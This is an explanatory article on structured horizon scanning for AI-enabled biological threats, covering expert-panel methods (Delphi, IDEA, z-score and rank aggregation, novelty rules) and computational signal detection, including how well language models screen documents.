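# Structured horizon scanning for emerging AI-enabled biological threats

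## What horizon scanning is and what it looks for in AI and biology

Horizon scanning is an organised search for early signs of important change, and it usually ends in a short list of developments that deserve attention. Governments, health services and groups of scientists use it to prepare for such changes. Since 2016 researchers have applied the method to biological engineering, and some now scan specifically for ways artificial intelligence (AI) could change what people can do in biology. Part of the aim is to notice AI-enabled biological threats early, meaning risks of serious biological harm, deliberate or accidental, that AI makes more likely or more severe.

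The OECD, an intergovernmental policy body of mostly wealthy countries, describes horizon scanning as "a technique for detecting early signs of potentially important developments". The US National Academies' *Safeguarding the Bioeconomy* (2020) adopted that definition. Ecologists add the condition that an issue must not yet be well known. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* (Sutherland, Aveling and colleagues, 2014) covered only medium- and long-term threats and opportunities that were not yet well recognised in conservation. By that standard, a panel of doctors would have no reason to list antibiotic resistance, grave as it is, because every doctor already knows about it.

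Scanners look for weak signals, which are early, ambiguous pieces of evidence that something may be changing, such as an odd result in a preprint or a company selling a new kind of service. From these signals they write up issues, each of which is one candidate development described in a short summary that a panel can score. An issue is normally a trend rather than a single event. The National Academies give the example of increasingly efficient genome engineering, as opposed to the discovery of CRISPR, the gene-editing tool that drove much of that trend. Panels often score issues with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts score anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then score again.

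The annual scans in conservation began after conservationists were slow to notice a problem with biofuels. President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce the fuels in his televised 2006 State of the Union address, and the European Union followed with similar measures. Conservationists had not discussed the environmental costs, which became apparent only much later. The Applied Ecologist's *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019) traces the first conservation scan, in 2009, to the uncomfortable thought that they could have seen the issue coming if they had been looking.

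### Forecasting, risk assessment, surveillance and monitoring

Some governments use "horizon scanning" to mean all thinking about the future, while others call that "foresight" and use "horizon scanning" only for the initial search. People also use the term for four activities that have different purposes.

Forecasting puts a probability on a stated event, such as foot-and-mouth disease establishing itself in New Zealand's livestock by a given date. It needs resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for judging whether a prediction was true or false. In 2010 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched a programme that ran four years of forecasting tournaments on questions of this kind, including the risk of Greece leaving the euro. Some contestants beat the others with surprising consistency. Generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions in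 tournaments are called superforecasters. They still need somebody to ask the question, and a horizon scan is one way to find questions worth asking.

Horizon-scanning panels judge likelihood, although scanners often insist that they do not predict anything. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) asked participants for a single score out of 1,000 that combined likelihood, impact and novelty, so the score included a rough forecast. Experts who advised the National Academies called the "hit rate" of a scan an inappropriate measure, because a government that heeds a warning may prevent the event it describes. Their objection is fair, but it is also convenient for scanners. Sutherland's 2014 panel accepted that one partial test of a scan is whether its topics later became major issues.

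Risk assessment starts from a danger that somebody has already identified, and estimates how likely it is and how much harm it would do. In *Trouble on the horizon*, a review of methods for anticipating invasive species, Hulme (2024) points out that assessors use scoring scales with no common standard, and that the choice between adding and multiplying the scores for likelihood and harm can reorder the whole list.

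Disease surveillance finds outbreaks that have already begun. Farming has a similar system for plant pests, on which the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization has published monthly reports since 1951. Because surveillance deals with organisms that are already present, its lead time, the time between a warning and the event or decision it concerns, is short. Horizon scanning provides more lead time but relies on much vaguer evidence.

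Short-range monitoring follows known items as they approach a known decision point, as Sweden's system for new medicines does. *The Early Awareness and Alert System in Sweden* (Eriksson, Wettermark and colleagues, 2017) describes a working group that tracks drugs likely to be approved within one to three years, most of them already in mid- or late-stage clinical trials. Swedes call this horizon scanning, but Eriksson and colleagues prefer "early awareness and alert system". Their term is more accurate, because the drug companies already know which drugs are coming and the group meets them every year to ask about them.

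### The dispute over species lists

Invasion biology shows why the definition of horizon scanning matters. Teams in the United States, Europe and Africa have produced ranked lists of foreign species likely to arrive and do damage, and many have called this a horizon scan. Hulme says they have misapplied the term. He calls this work "environmental scanning", in which experts take databases of species that have already invaded somewhere and rank the ones most likely to turn up next, usually within about five years. For Hulme, the purpose of a horizon scan is to identify changes in trade, technology, law or climate 10 to 20 years ahead that would alter the pattern of invasions, rather than to name species.

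His best evidence is that more than half of all alien species recorded since 1950 had no earlier record of establishing themselves outside their home range. A team that draws its candidates from a database of known invaders cannot list a species that has never invaded anywhere, no matter how good its experts are or how carefully they score.

Hulme does not dismiss the lists entirely. One ranked the quagga mussel as the top threat to Britain, and the mussel was found there five months after publication. Another rated the red imported fire ant a high risk for Europe, but the ant was already established in Sicily when the list was published. He also criticizes proper horizon scans. He thinks most of the "emerging" issues they found in his field were already well known to researchers. One 20-year scan of invasion science missed both a global pandemic and the rise of AI.

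Not everyone defines horizon scanning as narrowly as Hulme does. Kemp and colleagues cite a UK invasive-species exercise as an ordinary example. Hulme's time limit is also awkward for AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, publishes *AIxBio Horizon Scans* every six months, and they look only three years ahead. By Hulme's definition that is environmental scanning, yet three years is a long time in AI. His point about the pool of candidates applies much better to AI and biology. A panel that starts from a fixed list of recognised dangers and asks which of them AI makes worse is doing risk assessment. That may be well worth doing, but it will not find a change that nobody has put on the list. Hulme thinks the gap is smaller for pests and pathogens that threaten health, because automated systems monitor the news for them almost continuously. But those systems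 detect outbreaks, and would not detect that a task no longer needs a specialist laboratory.

### How the practice spread

Health services adopted horizon scanning early because they wanted to know which expensive technologies they would soon have to assess and pay for. Swedish efforts go back to the 1980s. Vogler (2022), in *Ready for the future?*, dates regular international exchange to 1997, when Denmark, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and the UK began to share information, with Canada and Switzerland as associates. A national centre opened at the University of Birmingham in 1998, and the university hosted the resulting network, EuroScan, from 1999. In 2014 the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir arrived at a very high price, and policymakers openly admitted that they had not been prepared. Vogler calls the interest that followed a second birth for the method. Eight countries founded the International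 Horizon Scanning Initiative in October 2019. Still, of the 44 countries in Vogler's 2019 survey, only six reported systematic scanning for new medicines, and 34 reported none.

The conservation scans have a looser purpose, since no regulator is waiting for their results. The first, *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010* (Sutherland, Clout and colleagues), included microplastic pollution among its topics. The series has appeared every year since. The seventeenth, *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues), narrowed 96 submissions to 15 issues.

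William Sutherland, the Cambridge zoologist who leads that series, also helped apply its procedure to bioengineering. For *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (2017), Wintle, Boehm and colleagues gathered 27 participants from the UK and the US, who reduced 70 issues to 20. They acknowledged that choosing issues is inherently subjective and that some of the more speculative ones might never happen. Three years later, Kemp and colleagues repeated the exercise with 38 people from 13 countries. They described the procedure as the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a relative of the Delphi method. The second list differed substantially from the first. Kemp and colleagues attributed this to a more varied panel, better methods and a broader definition of bioengineering, as well as to changes in the science, so the difference between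 the lists is not a measure of how far the field had moved.

Governments have also set up their own horizon scanning. The UK runs it through the Cabinet Office, the Netherlands and Switzerland have similar efforts, and Singapore has focused much of its work on automation. The National Academies found few documented scans by US federal agencies. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) drew on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025 and identified bioengineering as one of the key technologies. *Scan of scans*, by the German innovation research institute Fraunhofer ISI, contributed a synthesis of 64 openly available scans to that review.

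The OECD also asked for robust standards, and a test of existing reports shows why. Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, Fairweather and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies*, drew up a 35-item checklist of what a health-technology scan should disclose and tried it on 17 reports from their own institution, the UK's national scanning centre. Twenty of the items scored below 50%. Only 38% of the reports to which the item applied set out their search strategy, and none stated how certain its evidence was. The centre wrote the checklist after the reports, so the low scores are understandable, but they mean that an outsider often cannot tell whether a missing issue was rejected or never looked for.

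### The technologies in question

Four kinds of technology matter most for AI and biology. The first is the large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can answer questions, write code and direct other tools. A biologist might use one to summarise papers or write a program to analyse data.

A biological design tool is a specialised AI model that predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other biological parts. It learns mainly from biological data, such as the sequences and shapes of known proteins. Using one well has usually required some training in computational biology.

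An AI agent is an AI system, usually built around an LLM, that works towards a goal over many steps. It plans, runs software, checks the result and tries again with little human help. Agents can operate design tools for people who could not operate them alone. NTI's spring 2026 scan reports that coding agents have matured in ways that lower the barriers to computational biology.

Automated laboratories use robots to run experiments. Some of them, known as cloud labs, take orders over the internet, so customers don't need their own laboratory or, for standard services, much hands-on lab experience. Kemp and colleagues expected this kind of outsourcing to matter within five years.

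### Three questions about a capability shift

Horizon scanners in AI and biology look for capability shifts, which are changes in what people can do in biology, who can do it, or how much time, money and skill it takes.

Protein structure prediction is a harmless example of a change in what people can do, who can do it, and how much time and money it takes. Proteins are chains that fold into complicated shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. For decades, people could reliably learn the shape of most proteins only by experiment. In May 2020, Kemp and colleagues noted that machine learning had become substantially better at predicting shapes from sequences. That November, AlphaFold 2, from the AI company DeepMind, came close to experimental accuracy on many proteins in a blind international test. DeepMind and its partners have since put more than 200 million predicted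 structures online, so any student with a web browser can now look up what once required a specialist with access to expensive instruments. An experiment could take months or years, while a prediction takes minutes or hours of computing, and looking up an existing one is free.

This was a large shift on all three questions, though for a narrow task. Predicted shapes are less reliable for the flexible parts of a protein, and they do not show how the protein will behave in a living cell.

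The answers can change independently. A new model might let only a few leading laboratories do something unprecedented. A cloud lab may bring routine work within reach of many more people, even if it adds nothing to what the best scientists can do. The answers also depend on different evidence. Researchers often judge an AI system's abilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing AI systems with each other or with people. To learn who can do more because of the system, they need to measure uplift, how much better people do a task with AI than without it. A high benchmark score does not establish uplift, because the people who most need help may be unable to use what the model gives them.

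### Why a capability is not yet a threat

Kemp and colleagues described the promise of protein engineering for medicine and industry, but also warned that it could be deliberately misused. Whether a capability becomes a threat depends on several other factors.

Hardly anyone who gains a new ability in biology wants to hurt people with it. Intent is also hard to observe, and outsourcing makes it harder. Kemp and colleagues warn that a cloud lab may carry out work without asking what it is for. A scan that considered only malicious users would also miss the danger of accidents.

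Turning a digital design into something physical requires materials and skill. Suppliers or governments control some of the supplies and equipment, and laboratory work depends on practised judgement that written instructions convey poorly. Automation could weaken these barriers, which is one reason to scan for changes in laboratory services as well as in AI models.

Horizon scanning also looks for changes in defences, since some capability shifts make the world safer. The 2017 bioengineering panel listed platform technologies for responding to pandemics, which developers can adapt quickly from one disease to another. By the time the 2020 scan appeared, many of the COVID-19 vaccine candidates being tested had come from platforms first developed for other diseases, including influenza and Ebola.

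## How a panel collects, scores and chooses issues

The bioengineering scans borrowed their procedure from conservation. Participants write short summaries of developments they think deserve attention, and everyone scores the whole collection in private. The organisers cut the list roughly in half, and the panel meets to debate the remaining issues. Everyone then scores again in private, and the issues with the best scores form the final list.

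The table compares the bioengineering scans by Wintle and colleagues and Kemp and colleagues with the 2026 conservation scan by Sutherland and colleagues.

| | Bioengineering 2017 | Bioengineering 2020 | Conservation 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on the panel | 27 | 38 (25 at the workshop) | 26 |
| Issues in the first scoring | 70 | 83 | 88 (from 96 submissions) |
| Issues discussed | 34 | 41 | 35 |
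| Issues on the final list | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| How organisers combined scores | Mean of standardised scores | Mean of standardised scores | Median of ranks |

Scans like these have small budgets. In 2019 The Applied Ecologist put the annual budget of the conservation series at £9,000, and its organisers often spent less. For a panel of 26 that is about £350 a head, which might cover a train ticket and a hotel. Yet each member of the 2026 panel scored 88 issues, researched four or five of them and attended a workshop, so the experts must be donating most of their time or their employers must be paying for it.

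### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

When experts try to agree on an answer in a meeting, the most senior or most talkative person tends to have too much influence. Others withhold their doubts or drift towards the first number mentioned. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s partly to avoid these problems. In its usual form, according to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, a facilitator runs rounds of anonymous scoring and feedback until the experts agree or no longer want to change their scores.

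The IDEA protocol restores group discussion but keeps scoring private. Each expert first investigates the question alone and writes down an estimate. The group then sees all the estimates without names and discusses them, to share evidence and clear up differences over what the question means. Each expert then makes a second private estimate. The facilitator combines these arithmetically, so the experts don't have to agree.

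For questions about a quantity, experts usually give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. In the four-step version, they also state how confident they are that the truth lies within their range. Thinking about the extremes before making a best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies IDEA to AI risk. Experts estimate the numbers in a risk model and write a reason for each one. The organisers use the median of the first estimates to limit the effect of outliers, and steer the discussion towards points of disagreement.

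### Choosing the panel

A panel can only list what its members and their contacts have heard of. For the 2020 scan, a small group of experts recruited the other participants. They sought a balance of plant science, medicine, industry and biosecurity, and aimed for about half newcomers. They ended up with 23 natural scientists and 15 people from the humanities and social sciences. Kemp and colleagues say the participants came from 13 countries, but they name 14. Most participants came from rich countries, and Kemp and colleagues concede that industry, policymakers and communities were under-represented.

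Thirteen of the 38 panellists could not come to the workshop in Cambridge, including every participant from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia. The group that chose the final list was therefore less international than the group that had supplied the candidate issues. Finding people with the right expertise is a further difficulty for scans that cover AI. The conservation organisers told The Applied Ecologist that they had particularly struggled to find people with a good grasp of the wide range of new technologies.

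There is poor evidence that picking more eminent experts improves a panel's judgements. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of coral-eating starfish and the number of days of unusually warm water. Data later became available for 13 of the questions. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy.

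Recommendations from colleagues did not help much either. Participants nominated men as experts 85 times and women 37 times, but the men were more overconfident. Ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so 61% of the time for men and 81% for women. Hemming and colleagues did not know how many men and women worked in the field, so they could not say whether the nominations were biased. Most participants had a background in ecology, usually marine, so the study does not show that a panel could do without specialists. It does suggest that inviting well-known experts and asking them to recommend others makes a panel less varied without making it much more accurate.

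Large panels seem unnecessary for scoring. Groups of five to nine people did as well on the reef questions as all 58 who finished the exercise combined. Hemming and colleagues recommend starting with 10 to 12, because about a quarter of their participants dropped out. Collecting issues takes more people, because an issue that only one person in a thousand has noticed will not reach a panel of ten unless somebody looks for that person. The 2026 conservation panel consulted about 700 people, more than a tenth of them outside Europe, North America, Australia, New Zealand and Japan. A small panel that consults a very large network is probably better for AI and biology too.

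### Writing issues of similar breadth

In both bioengineering scans, participants submitted between two and five issues each. A panel cannot fairly compare a broad issue, such as "regulation of bioengineering", with a narrow one, such as a single new rule. The broad issue contains dozens of narrower ones, and a scorer who can think of one important example will give the whole topic a high mark. Wintle and colleagues found that broad issues typically score higher for this reason. Broad issues also tend to be well known already and too vague to guide a decision.

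The 2017 organisers showed participants how specific an issue should be by sending them one topic written at five levels of detail. The topic was dual-use research, which people could use to help or to harm. Level 1 was dual-use research as a whole, which was too broad, and Level 5 was a single recent symposium about a pause on one type of such research, which was too narrow. Participants were to aim for Level 3, illustrated by the changing regulation of that type of research. The organisers also merged duplicate issues, and after the first scoring they split one issue that described two separate innovations.

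The conservation organisers have a different impression of how breadth affects scores. After ten scans, they told The Applied Ecologist that the most successful issues were often specific, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic. The two observations could both be true if broad issues score well for impact but poorly for novelty. Both rest on organisers' experience, but they could be tested fairly easily by giving two panels the same topic at different breadths and comparing the scores.

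Asking for Level 3 works less well when the important change cuts across many issues. The 2020 workshop identified seven underlying themes, including misuse and the convergence of different technologies, but the panel judged none of them precise enough for the list. AI was part of the convergence theme, and machine learning came up within the issues on protein engineering and human genomics, but AI does not appear in any of the 20 titles. Kemp and colleagues sensibly published the themes next to the list, since a reader who looked only at the titles would have missed the connection.

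While preparing for the 2026 workshop, Sutherland and colleagues realised that participants had used generative AI to prepare two of the submitted issues. The panel examined both more strictly than the others, and neither reached the top 15. Because there were only two and they faced a stricter standard, this result doesn't show whether they were worse than the other issues.

### Scoring and combining the scores

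In the bioengineering scans, participants gave each issue a single score out of 1,000 for "suitability", which combined plausibility, impact and novelty. Impact included indirect effects on society through funding or regulation. As a separate check on novelty, participants also answered a yes-or-no question about whether they had heard of the issue before. In 2020 they had about three weeks to score the long list and could not give two issues the same score.

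A single score combines all three criteria, so an almost certain minor development and a very unlikely catastrophe can both get 500. Kemp and colleagues considered scoring each criterion separately and asking for estimates of uncertainty, but rejected both. They thought separate scores would burden participants for little benefit, and they wanted to keep the results comparable with those from 2017. They also argued that experts are poor at estimating their own uncertainty.

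This looks like the wrong choice for a scan of AI-enabled biological threats, because a government would respond very differently to the two kinds of issue that score 500. The point about uncertainty is also only partly right. In the reef study, the typical participant's 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time, which is overconfident but still useful. A better reason not to ask for a range around a suitability score is that suitability has no true value to be uncertain about. Plausibility does have one if the issue is specific enough, so it would make sense to score plausibility separately and attach a range to it. Organisers would then have to publish the separate scores because, as Hulme warned about risk assessments, the ranking can depend on whether they add or multiply them.

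People also use scales differently. Some never go above 400, while others give half the list more than 800. The following invented example shows what can happen when four people score three issues.

| Scorer | Robot labs | Cheap sequencing | AI notebooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 300 | 250 | 200 |
| Ben | 320 | 280 | 240 |
| Carla | 280 | 240 | 200 |
| Dev | 500 | 700 | 900 |
| **Mean raw score** | 350 | 367.5 | 385 |
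| **Mean standardised score** | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| **Median rank (1 is best)** | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Ana, Ben and Carla all put robot labs first and AI notebooks last. Dev puts AI notebooks first and robot labs last, and gives much higher scores overall. AI notebooks have the highest raw mean because Dev's scores are more spread out and so have more influence on the ranking. Dev separates the best issue from the worst by 400 points, and Ana by only 100. Dev's higher scores alone would not change the ranking, since adding 300 points to every issue leaves the order the same.

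Both bioengineering scans corrected for this with standardised scores, or z-scores:

z = (score − that person's mean score) ÷ that person's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out a person's scores are. Ana's mean is 250 and her standard deviation is 50, so her scores become 1, 0 and −1. Dev's mean is 700 and standard deviation is 200, so Dev's scores become −1, 0 and 1. Each person now has the same influence, and the average for robot labs is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) ÷ 4, or 0.5, which puts them first, as most of the panel wanted.

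The 2026 conservation scan used ranks instead. The organisers converted each person's scores to ranks from 1 to 88 and, after the second round, took the median rank of each issue. Ranks lose more information than z-scores. If someone scores one issue far above the rest, a z-score partly preserves the gap, while a rank records only that the issue came first. The organisers also gave participants the list in one of three orders, so that the same issues would not always come last, when scorers are tired.

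### Known dangers and the novelty rule

After the first scoring, the organisers keep roughly the top half of the issues, and the novelty criterion can do the most harm at this stage. The 2026 conservation scan treated an issue as too well known if more than 55% of participants had heard of it, and three issues failed that test. The organisers had already set aside six submissions about changes in government funding because, Sutherland and colleagues explain, these changes were already happening and widely discussed. That is consistent with the scan's purpose, but the published list therefore omits a subject that many conservationists evidently thought important that year.

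The 2020 bioengineering scan had no such cut-off, and its list was not very novel. On average, 70.5% of participants had heard of each issue on the shortlist and 69.0% of each issue on the final list, so a typical issue would have failed the conservation test. Because the two averages are so close, the novelty criterion seems to have had almost no effect in the second round.

For AI and biology, a strict novelty rule would be the more serious mistake, because many capability shifts are likely to be changes of degree in something familiar. Biologists have known for years that an LLM can answer questions about their work. A panel that rejected the subject as old news could miss the year in which the answers became good enough to replace a specialist. The conservation scan's definition partly addresses this problem by also admitting a known issue if there has been "a significant step-change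 in impact". The scan also lets participants argue for keeping an issue that is too well known, and in 2026 they saved one. In 2017, Wintle and colleagues let participants save issues that were about to be eliminated, and the participants saved two.

It would be safer to keep a second list of known dangers, with a note on what has changed since the last scan, though this would be less exciting to read. There is little evidence on whether rescued issues deserve their places, but a second list takes little effort and does not compete with new issues for space.

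Organisers may also be asking the wrong people whether an issue is novel. Wintle and colleagues wanted issues that were relatively unknown outside biological engineering, yet they measured familiarity by asking a panel made up largely of people who worked in that field. An issue that every biosecurity specialist has heard of may be new to a health minister. If the report is meant for ministers, organisers should ask some officials which issues they recognise.

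### Discussion and the second score

Before the 2017 workshop, each participant investigated three or four shortlisted issues, and each issue had two or three investigators. The investigators were generally not experts in the topic and had not submitted the issue themselves. The 2020 organisers called the same role "cynic". Without it, the person promoting an issue would often have been the only participant who knew much about it.

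The 2020 panel spent about ten minutes on each of its 41 issues, or nearly seven hours in total. The person who had proposed an issue could not speak about it until at least three others had. In a letter published with the reviews of the paper by Kemp and colleagues, the journal described the "loud voice" effect as the method's main weakness and accepted the speaking-order rule as a response to it. The journal also called the participants "self-selected experts", a problem the rule does not address.

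The 2020 organisers also appointed four devil's advocates without telling the group who they were. They asked two to submit more speculative and transformative issues, and two to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. The first pair proposed nine issues, of which six reached the shortlist and four (44%) reached the final 20, compared with 24% of the whole long list. Kemp and colleagues call this disproportionate success, but the sample is small, and nine issues drawn at random from the long list would do at least as well about one time in seven. The pair's proposals were also not much more novel than the rest, since on average 68% of participants had heard of them. The method takes little effort and is worth repeating, but this trial does not establish that it works.

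The second scoring changed the list greatly. Eleven of the final 20 issues had ranked outside the top 20 the first time, as had four of the final top five. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation shifted people's views. Some of the movement must have had other causes, because a third of the original scorers were absent and those present were comparing 41 issues instead of 83. Deliberation may also have changed people's views without making them better informed.

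Panels may also adjust the result at the end. The 2017 panel merged two overlapping issues, which made room for the issue ranked 21st, and voted to remove brain–machine interfaces as outside the scope of biological engineering. The 2020 panel used a broader definition, and its list included electronic probes that fuse with living neurons. It left its top 20 unchanged. Those 20 issues had similar scores, so the published list groups them by when they might matter instead of ranking them.

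### Experiments on discussion

Kemp and colleagues justify the discussion by citing earlier research in which sharing information made Delphi-style forecasts more accurate. In the reef study, participants saw their own group's anonymous estimates and exchanged comments by email for ten days. Of the 58 who completed the second round, 44 changed at least one best guess, and 36 of those became more accurate overall.

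Some of the gain came from correcting simple mistakes. One participant answered 60 to the question about starfish, then changed it to 0.6 after rechecking the data. The true figure was 0.14. Other participants had misunderstood two of the questions. Discussion is very good at catching such errors, which may be just as common when 38 people from different fields read short summaries of unfamiliar technologies.

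The effect on the group averages was much smaller. Six of the eight groups became slightly more accurate, but when a group's best estimate moved, it typically moved in the right direction only 52% of the time. Averaging reduced error more than discussion did. Before any discussion, the typical group average had about a quarter less error than the typical individual, on the measure Hemming and colleagues used. The second round removed roughly another eighth. No control group revised its estimates without discussion, so even that improvement may have come partly from people reconsidering their answers.

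A later test found a similar pattern. For *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) assembled five groups of five people, mostly early-career psychologists. Each person estimated the chance that each of 25 published findings in the social and behavioural sciences had held up when other researchers repeated the studies. The average estimates were on the correct side of 50% for 21 of the 25 findings. After discussion, 254 individual judgements were closer to the truth, 121 were further from it and 250 had not changed. Twenty of the 25 people became more accurate.

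The average improvement was modest. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Participants scored between about 0.13 and 0.25 before discussion, and discussion lowered the average by 0.03. Here too everybody took part in the discussion, so there was no comparison with people who had reconsidered their answers without it.

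The experiments provide fairly good evidence for averaging several private judgements and weaker evidence for discussing them first. It is less clear how far either result applies to horizon scanning. The experiments had answers that could be checked, such as the number of starfish on a reef or whether a finding held up, but no one can look up the correct suitability score for "edible vaccines in plants". There is therefore no way to show that the 11 issues promoted in the second round of the 2020 scan were better than the ones they replaced. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge Harold Sackman's 1975 criticism that Delphi gives unjustified confidence to subjective opinions, but reply that structured judgement is warranted where data are missing. That is reasonable, as long as readers treat the z-scores as standardised opinions rather than measurements.

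Researchers also disagree about whether every expert should count equally. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgments* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2018) describes a continuing dispute over how best to collect and combine judgements. The classical method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. But *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) reports that this method often gives all the weight to a few people, and in many cases to just one. Suitable test questions would also be hard to find for a horizon scan, because it can take ten years to learn whether somebody was right about an emerging technology. Equal weights are the sensible default for now.

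### The lone dissenter

In the invented example, Dev might be careless or might be the only person on the panel who has used an AI notebook, but the arithmetic is the same either way. Under the median-rank method, AI notebooks finish last whether Dev puts them first or last. With mean z-scores, Dev's disagreement raises their score from −1 to −0.5. The Applied Ecologist explains that the conservation organisers moved from means to medians to reduce bias. The change protected against slips like the 60 starfish, but made it less likely that one well-informed person would influence the result.

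This matters more for AI and biology than for most subjects. Few people follow both fields closely, so a panel drawn from the two will contain many members who know something that no other member does. A machine-learning engineer may have seen a new AI agent do a task that the biologists believe is years away, or a biologist may know that an impressive computational result fails in the laboratory.

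The best remedies apply before anyone calculates an average. Some versions of Delphi require people with extreme answers to justify them, and the facilitator passes the reasons on anonymously. The replication experiment by Wintle and colleagues indirectly supports asking for reasons. People who gave a wider range of reasons made more accurate judgements, although the finding was exploratory and careful people may simply write more. A facilitator can also start with the issues on which scores differ most, as the AI risk modellers do, instead of giving every issue the same ten minutes.

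After the scoring, organisers can publish the individual scores to show where panellists disagreed. Kemp and colleagues released every anonymous score sheet from their 2020 scan, so anyone can look for issues that most of the panel scored low but two or three people scored near the top. Organisers could also publish a short list of such issues, with the dissenters' reasons for each.

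## How computer searches look for early signals

The organisers of the 2026 conservation scan found their candidate issues by consulting about 700 people. A computer search goes through documents instead, often hundreds of thousands, and may find work that none of those people has heard of. It produces a list of candidates for experts to score.

The OECD review of technology scans lists AI-enabled analytics among recent advances in methods. The OECD's *AI in Strategic Foresight*, produced with the World Economic Forum, draws on a survey of 167 practitioners, most of whom already use AI to scan for signals. People who like AI may have been more likely to respond, so the true share of users could be lower. According to the World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025), 43% of the civil-society respondents who had used AI found it highly useful,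 and the most prominent worry was the quality of its output.

### From documents to candidate issues

How early a search can detect a signal depends largely on its sources. Garcia Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues suggest preprints, patents, clinical trial registries, venture capital investments and early conference presentations. For AI and biology, funding records can reveal projects that have not yet produced results, and code repositories show whether others are reusing a new tool. News reports cover product launches that never appear in a journal.

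The UK's national scanning centre keeps a standing list of sources. According to *IOATLAS* (O'Keefe, Green and colleagues, 2025), staff extracted every source used in the centre's briefing notes between 2017 and 2021. The list stops analysts from forgetting a useful registry, but it favours the kinds of source they already read.

*Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval* (Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes free software that the same centre built for the next steps. One program sends a list of queries to Google News, collects up to 100 articles for each and removes duplicates. It ranks the articles first by how high Google placed them, then by how many queries found them. The program treats articles as duplicates only if both the title and web address match, so a press release that 20 websites reprint can still count as 20 articles.

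Software can then group documents by subject. It converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. *BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this technique to trace the early history of 25 topics in AI research. A language model extracted possible subtopics from the abstracts of papers, and the software merged those whose embeddings were similar enough. If the threshold for merging is too loose, separate ideas merge, and if it is too strict, one growing idea splits into several small groups that don't seem to be growing.

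People still have to review the results. Zhou and colleagues put their subtopics through four statistical filters for growth, and 125 passed. Two AI researchers then checked each one against its underlying papers, and 66 made the final list. Clinicians help with the screening in Spain's health-technology programme, which Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues (2025) evaluate in *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning*.

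### Why a jump from two papers to eight is weak evidence

A simple way to measure growth is to compare a topic's share of its field with its previous best:

share = papers on the topic in a year ÷ all papers in the field that year

lift = this year's share ÷ the highest share in any earlier year

Zhou and colleagues required a lift of at least 1.2. If a topic goes from two papers to eight while its field doubles in size, the topic's share of the field doubles.

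| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on the topic | 2 | 8 |
| Papers in the field | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The number of papers has quadrupled, but the lift is only 2, because half of the apparent growth came from the field.

Even a lift of 2 could easily be luck. If the topic's underlying share had not changed, each of the ten papers would have had a two-in-three chance of appearing in the second year, when the field published twice as much. The probability that eight or more would do so is about 30%. A search that followed 1,000 topics like this one, none of them really growing, would therefore find about 300 jumps at least as large, compared with about 55 if the field had stayed the same size. A rise from 200 papers to 800 in the doubled field also has a lift of 2, but chance would almost never produce it.

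These calculations assume that the papers are independent, but they often aren't. One laboratory may split a project into four papers, or a journal may publish a special issue. Zhou and colleagues excluded review articles from their counts because a single review mentions many topics and would make all of them seem to grow.

Stricter tests look for a burst, meaning a run of papers too large for the topic's earlier rate to explain, and check that it lasts. Zhou and colleagues also required that a topic was rare before its rise and didn't fade afterwards. Even the fastest-growing topic needed three years of data to pass. They had enough data because they were studying the past, but NTI's scans cover only three years. A live scan has to accept weaker evidence and more false alarms, and leave more of the sorting to people.

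### How well language models screen documents

Horizon scanning teams now use LLMs to search for documents, decide which are relevant and draft summaries. *OP56 Comparing Large Language Models For Horizon Scanning* (O'Keefe and Marshall, 2025) compared the features of 25 models and found that 19 could run on an organisation's own computers. Running models locally matters in biosecurity because a list of search queries may itself be sensitive.

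Researchers judge a search by its recall, the share of relevant items it retrieves, and its precision, the share of retrieved items that are relevant. If a collection contains 100 relevant documents and a search returns 200, of which 80 are relevant, recall is 80% and precision is 40%. Recall matters more early in a scan, because reviewers can discard irrelevant articles but won't see relevant ones that the search missed.

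Most of the evidence comes from medical reviews. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (2026) describes 12,360 runs with 515 prompts. Recall averaged 83.6% and precision 18.5%, so the models missed about a sixth of the relevant papers, and most of what they kept was irrelevant. The prompts that scored best on a combined measure had higher precision, at 28.6%, but lower recall, at 72.2%. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* (2026), two versions of Meta's Llama model achieved recall of 67.5% and 80%, too low for either to reject papers unaided. Both studies used open models well behind the best available in late 2026, so a scan starting now would probably do better.

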